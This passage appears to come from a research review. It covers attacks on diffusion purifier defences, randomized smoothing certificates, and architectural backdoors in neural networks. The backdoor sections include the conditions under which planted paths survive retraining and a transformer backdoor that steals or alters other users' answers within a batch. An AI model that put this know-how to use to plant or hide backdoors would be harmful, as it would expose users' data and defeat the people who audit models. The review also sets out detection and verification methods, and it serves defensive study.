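| Original test of DiffPure, with the adjoint method | 70.6% |
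| Approximate direct gradients (Lee and Kim) | 46.8% |
| Exact gradients, majority vote of ten purifications (Kassis and colleagues) | 39.5% |
| Attacker knows the noise (Yuezhang and Wei) | 23.7% |
| Exact gradients, attack succeeds if any of ten purifications fails (Kassis and colleagues) | 17.2% |

Yuezhang and Wei count the 23.7% as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to randomness masking the gradients. With the noise fixed, their purifier shrank a cluster of slightly altered copies of an image to about a quarter of its radius, so less of the attacker's change reached the classifier. But it did not restore the original image, since purified images were more than three times as far from the original as the attacked ones.

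Their test is stricter than most real situations, because an attacker normally cannot know the noise. This unpredictability may give some protection against a single attempt, but much less if the attacker can keep trying. An image that fools the system 20% of the time has an 89% chance of fooling it at least once in ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues recommend a majority vote over several purifications because it prevents an attacker from succeeding through one lucky attempt.

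MimicDiffusion, a more elaborate purifier, failed more severely. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.7% accuracy, but the gradient used in its evaluation omitted the path through the guide, which was the only path from the input to the answer. Kassis and colleagues restored that path and measured 25.8% accuracy under a majority vote, and 2.7% when any failure among 128 purifications counted against the defence.

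They also devised an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which added noise does not easily hide. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to at most 3.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. The attack uses a perceptual measure to limit how different the image looks, so it can exceed the 8/255 budget. It also reduced the accuracy of a purified, adversarially trained classifier to 0.8%, so it does not show a weakness specific to purifiers.

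*TARO* (2026) confirms that standard diffusion purifiers score 0% under this attack and reports 90.1% for a new purifier. The 90.1% result comes from the new purifier's inventors and needs an independent adaptive test.

Such tests are rare because they require so much computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion purifier processed only 16 images a day on each A100, a data-centre chip, and left worst-case accuracy at 14.1%. Athalye and colleagues had argued that a defence isn't more robust just because attacking it takes longer. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to compute exact gradients with less memory.

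Some researchers still test their own defences with approximate gradients. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests its purifier with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation because exact gradients would take too much computation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this can mislead. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change a clean image, so g(x) = x is a good substitute for them when computing gradients. Diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably, so the same substitute gives poor gradients.

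### Noise with a guarantee

Randomized smoothing also adds noise, but it comes with a proof of robustness. It adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel in many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image, in straight-line distance, without changing that answer.

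Suppose the classifier labels a share p of all possible noisy copies "cat", where p is above one half. An attacker shifts the image by a distance r. Let u be a noisy copy's position along the direction of the shift, measured from the original image. Before the shift, u follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Afterwards its mean is r. The shift multiplies the probability density of each noisy copy by

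exp((2ru − r²) / 2σ²)

This factor grows with u, so copies with a low u become rarer. The worst possible classifier would put all its "cat" answers there, answering "cat" only when u is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the shift, the share of "cat" answers is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is smaller than

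R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.5, the classifier still labels at least 61% of the noisy copies "cat". This bound is calculated for the worst possible classifier, so it holds for any real one, however complicated, and whether or not the attacker has good gradients.

More noise increases σ but usually lowers p, because ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. So Cohen and colleagues needed a classifier that works well under noise. They reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, meaning that the classifier labelled 49% of images correctly with a guarantee that the label would hold under any change up to that size.

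*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead puts an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the procedure as adding noise, removing it with the diffusion model, and classifying the result. The proof applies to the denoiser and the classifier as a single function, so neither needs any special property. The method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 to 71%, without retraining either network.

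The defence takes a lot of computation because a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million both run on 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image. The system needs this many copies because it can only estimate p from a sample. If all 10,000 copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.6 when σ is 0.5. If there are only ten copies and all of them agree, the same confidence supports only p ≥ 0.501 and a radius of about 0.001, so a majority vote over ten purifications guarantees almost no robustness, though it may help in practice.

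DiffPure and denoised smoothing contain nearly the same parts but support different claims. DiffPure's original 70.6% accuracy was measured against particular attacks, and it fell when better ones appeared. A better attack cannot lower denoised smoothing's certified accuracy, except in the unlikely case that a sampling error made the certified figure too high. A defence without a proof can still be sound, and adversarial training has held up through years of adaptive attacks, but the evidence for such a defence can come only from repeated attempts to break it.

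In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapt a multi-step denoising process to each input and still prove a robustness guarantee for the whole process. They report improvements in both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

Smoothed classifiers still have adversarial examples outside the certified radius. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same certificate to measure the size of the misclassified region around such an example. Kassis and colleagues object that certified radii are too small to cover many changes people would not notice. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Changing each by 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit, moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, which is about twelve times the radius at which denoised smoothing reaches 71% certified accuracy.

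## Architectures built to hide a backdoor

Any weakness in the designs discussed so far was accidental. An attacker who supplies the architecture can also deliberately add a harmful component, which can survive retraining that would remove an ordinary backdoor. But the component has to appear in the model's computation graph, the complete layout of its operations and connections, where a defender can look for it.

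### Why retraining removes an ordinary backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker on a road sign. Attackers usually plant it in the weights. They may poison the training data by adding the trigger to some images and mislabelling those images, or they may edit the weights of a trained network directly. The network still does well on ordinary images, so a normal accuracy test doesn't detect the backdoor.

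A backdoor stored in a model's weights lasts only as long as those weights do. Further training on clean data changes the weights, and nothing in that data reinforces the response to the trigger. Retraining from scratch replaces all the weights.

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, planted backdoors in classifiers of German road signs, then trained the classifiers further on Belgian signs. In the example they show, a backdoor from poisoned data faded gradually, while one made by editing weights disappeared after a single pass through the new data.

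### A path that training cannot change

Bober-Irizar and colleagues also built a backdoor into the architecture itself. An extra path takes the original image past the learned layers, checks it for the trigger using fixed operations, and adds the result to a later layer. That layer then receives

h(x) + t(x)

where h(x) comes from the normal layers and t(x) from the extra path. Without the trigger, t(x) is close to zero, so the network trains almost normally. With the trigger, t(x) is large enough to swamp h(x). The path contains no weights, so retraining has nothing in it to change.

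The table shows results on CIFAR-10, where the trigger is a small checkerboard in the corner of the image. For each attack, Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained 50 networks and kept the one that was best for the attacker, as a real attacker could.

| Attack | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
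| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, 10% is no better than guessing, so the architectural attack was about as effective as poisoned data at this stage. Its advantage appeared only when the researchers reset all the weights and retrained the networks to recognise 12 celebrities. The other two backdoors then had no effect, but the architectural one still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing. In one example, the network labelled every face as the same actor.

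Bober-Irizar and colleagues give three conditions for such a backdoor:

- A direct path must run from the input to the output with no learned weights that could cancel the signal. If the path often reacts to clean images, the rest of the network can learn to compensate.
- The detector must work whatever the weights are. An attacker who doesn't know the weights cannot predict what the trigger will look like after several learned layers, so the detector has to read the original image.
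- To force a particular wrong answer, the path must treat the classes differently. Theirs did not, so it could only cause errors.

The first condition also suggests a defence, which is to reject any architecture with such a path. This need not rule out ordinary skip connections, because in a ResNet the image passes through a learned layer before it reaches the first shortcut.

### Triggers of any form

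The original design recognised only one kind of pattern and slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fixed both problems. They showed that fixed operations can recognise any pattern the attacker chooses and force the network to give a chosen answer, whatever its weights.

One paper describes twelve types of architectural backdoor, which combine two ways of detecting the trigger, three ways of carrying the signal and two goals (forcing a chosen answer or causing any error). All twelve worked every time on CIFAR-10. Half slowed the network by no more than about 5.4%, though one made it more than 100 times slower. The median backdoor took nine lines of code.

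The detector has no effect on training if it outputs exactly zero on clean images. Langford and colleagues trained networks with and without a backdoor from the same random start, and the final weights were identical. Testing accuracy or inspecting the weights would not reveal such a backdoor.

### Searching for designs that are easy to exploit

Developers sometimes let software choose an architecture by comparing many candidates, a method called neural architecture search. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried to use this method to produce a backdoor, but its effect was too small to change many predictions, and further training removed it. They suspected the search allowed too few kinds of connection.

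In *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022), Pang, Li and colleagues looked for architectures that a second network, the trigger generator, could easily learn to exploit, rather than trying to produce a trigger detector. Each candidate had six connections with five options for each, giving 5⁶, or 15,625, possible designs.

Training every candidate would take too long, so the search estimated how quickly the generator would learn against an untrained version of each one. In a test on 900 random designs, this estimate correlated closely with the attack's eventual success but only weakly with ordinary accuracy. An attacker who runs the search can therefore favour exploitable designs that still look competitive.

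The table shows results on CIFAR-10. For the last column, Pang and colleagues kept the generator fixed and retrained the classifier from scratch on clean data.

| Architecture | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 94.3% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.1% | 59.7% | 31.2% |
| First random design | 91.9% | 53.2% | 39.7% |
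| Second random design | 92.1% | 47.0% | 45.0% |

The search did find a more exploitable design, but the result looks more like a strong adversarial attack on a weak architecture than the activation of a planted backdoor. The generator makes a different trigger for each image, and it succeeded more than half the time against an ordinary ResNet-18. Retraining cut the attack's success rate by 17 points on the chosen design and by only 2 on the second random design, so surviving retraining was not unique to the chosen design. On CIFAR-100, the attack's success rate after retraining was only five points higher on the chosen design than on ResNet-18.

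It is also unclear what makes the design weak. Pang and colleagues varied the filter sizes on five of its connections and got attack success rates from 48% to 87%, while ordinary accuracy stayed between 91.7% and 94.7%. They suspect some combinations form shortcuts for recognising triggers, but they have not shown this. A defender looking for a suspicious extra path would find none, because the architecture search uses only standard parts.

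### Planted leaks between users

Expert routing can accidentally let one user's request affect another's. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest supplier could plant a much more efficient leak in an ordinary transformer. When a request contains the attacker's trigger, the altered model moves data between users in the same batch. The attacker can receive another user's answer, replace it, or steer the model while it is writing the answer.

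Copying or replacing an answer works whenever the trigger fires. To steal the victim's question, the attacker must also steer the model into repeating it in its answer. Küchler and colleagues tested this on 100 text samples. With the best choice of layer, it worked 88% of the time on Gemma-2B, 100% on Qwen2-VL-2B and 99% on Apertus-8B. The unaltered models repeated the text 5% to 8% of the time.

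The attacker normally can't choose who shares a batch, so this backdoor suits indiscriminate eavesdropping better than spying on a particular person. It also may not survive retraining, because its detector relies on numbers that the trained model computes from the trigger. But many users never retrain a model. Küchler and colleagues think the main danger comes from third parties who convert models to another format or share modified copies. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) extends research on architectural backdoors to models that handle both images and text.

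### Proving that users stay separate

Küchler and colleagues also built a check that looks for leaks without knowing the trigger. It gives each user in a batch a numbered label and follows the labels through every operation in the graph. Each value carries the lowest and highest labels of the users who could have influenced it. When an operation combines two values with labels (a, b) and (c, d), the result carries

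(min(a, c), max(b, d))

If the model adds two values from user 2, the result is still labeled (2, 2). If it then adds a value from user 3, the result is labeled (2, 3), which shows that the two users' data has mixed. Later operations cannot remove this evidence, because the lowest label can never rise and the highest can never fall. The model's weights carry a neutral label that leaves the others unchanged. If every output carries only its own user's label, the check proves that the graph keeps the users separate.

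The researchers ran the check on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. All the files used ONNX, a format that stores a model as a graph of standard operations. The check proved 361 files safe, found leaks in 269, and reached no verdict on the other 1,050. It can reach a verdict only when the size of every array is known in advance and it has a rule for every operation.

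The 269 leaks were unintentional and came from dynamic quantization, which saves memory by rounding numbers to 256 levels spread across their current range. In these files, the range covered the whole batch. If the values in a batch run from −1 to 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart. If another user's request raises the maximum to 9, the gap grows to about 0.039, so the model rounds everyone's numbers more coarsely. Küchler and colleagues say this leak may be hard to exploit.

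A proof of safety covers only the input sizes checked. A planted path could activate at a different size, so a company would have to check every version it runs. The method also assumes that the compiler, which turns the graph into executable code, can be trusted, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing.

### Does a complicated graph hide a backdoor better?

Schneier's argument that complexity makes a system harder to analyse applies to people who inspect a model by eye. Langford and colleagues asked 11 people from a university computer science department, five of them undergraduates, to examine model code. They had two minutes per model and knew that it might contain a backdoor. They found the planted part in 11 of 30 viewings of backdoored models (37%), and wrongly suspected something harmless in 10 of 25 viewings of clean ones.

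Complex code and unfamiliar functions drew suspicion whether or not they were malicious. The detection rate ranged from four of five viewings for one network to one of eight for another. Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal because the sample was small. The study did not compare simple and complex versions of the same network, so it cannot show how much complexity helped to hide the backdoors.

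In another part of the study, participants who had not been warned about backdoors chose between pairs of models. They picked the backdoored one in 12 of 36 choices, mostly for reasons such as familiarity and coding style. Langford and colleagues also gave the six backdoored models to two chatbots in January 2024. Google's Bard found many of the backdoors but also flagged harmless code, while GPT-3.5 found none. Both chatbots are far behind current models, so these results are weak evidence of what AI reviewers can do now.

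Comparing a model's graph with a trusted reference is more reliable than judging whether the graph looks suspicious. The comparison is easiest for a standard design, where any extra path shows up as a difference. But popular implementations of even a standard design like ResNet-18 differ from the original and from one another, as Langford and colleagues note, so a small difference may not indicate a backdoor. A new design may have no independent reference.

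The reviewer also has to compare the final graph. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes attacks in which a dishonest compiler or conversion tool adds the backdoor path after training. The source code then looks clean, and the change appears only in the final graph. Some drawing tools don't show it because they leave out operations without weights, which this kind of backdoor uses.

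A larger network does not always give an attacker many more places to hide a backdoor. Langford and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know the weights can detect a trigger only where the data is still interpretable, usually at the input, the output or a module with frozen weights. A reviewer can concentrate on those places, however many learned layers lie between them. The user can also add small learned layers before and after the model to distort the trigger before it reaches the detector. In Langford and colleagues' tests, this disrupted the backdoors and preserved accuracy.

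An attacker who alters a model after training knows its weights and is less restricted. Küchler and colleagues' backdoor reads values from inside the model. Their check still finds it because the check covers every operation. It took less than 30 minutes on even the most complex model they analysed. Complexity therefore hinders human reviewers more than it hinders an automated check for one precisely defined property, though unfamiliar operations remain a problem for both.

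No such check exists for backdoors in general. Childress and colleagues say that comparing graphs takes little computation but works poorly against malicious logic spread over many layers. Searching for inputs that set off a backdoor works poorly when the trigger has several parts. Formal verification, which tries to prove that no input within a given range can cause the bad behaviour, becomes impractical beyond about ten million parameters. Childress and colleagues recommend combining methods. They also note that public tests of backdoor detectors mostly use poisoned data or altered weights, so a good score is weak evidence that a detector can find a path planted in the architecture.

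The survey's descriptions of the studies it cites may not be reliable. It describes the participants in Langford and colleagues' study as professional reviewers. It also credits Bober-Irizar and colleagues with removing a planted path and cutting the attack's success rate from 100% to 2%, but their 2022 paper doesn't include that experiment.

### Warnings outside research

Childress and colleagues contradict themselves about whether anyone has used an architectural backdoor outside research. They describe files from public model collections as the first confirmed examples, but elsewhere call such files only suspicious, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the hidden paths.

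They also say that a security scanner flagged 352,000 issues in 51,700 models for structures resembling architectural backdoors. That figure comes from the original announcement, Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), where it covers unsafe or suspicious issues of every kind, including files that can run code when opened. The announcement gives no separate count for architectural backdoors.

The scanner's warning also doesn't prove an attack. *PAIT ONNX 200*, Palo Alto Networks' page explaining the warning, describes an architectural backdoor as typically a parallel path from input to output, and advises users to inspect a drawing of the graph. Harmless models can have unusual paths too. In the forum thread *security warning on model.onnx*, the user hugging-joe asked the developers of a text model about such a warning. The developers called it a false positive, probably caused by their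 model's unconventional sequence of computations, and linked to their conversion code so that others could check.

A more recent warning, Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, reports a "Suspicious" result from a July 2026 scan of a model on Nvidia's own account but identifies no trigger. None of these warnings documents a working architectural backdoor outside research.
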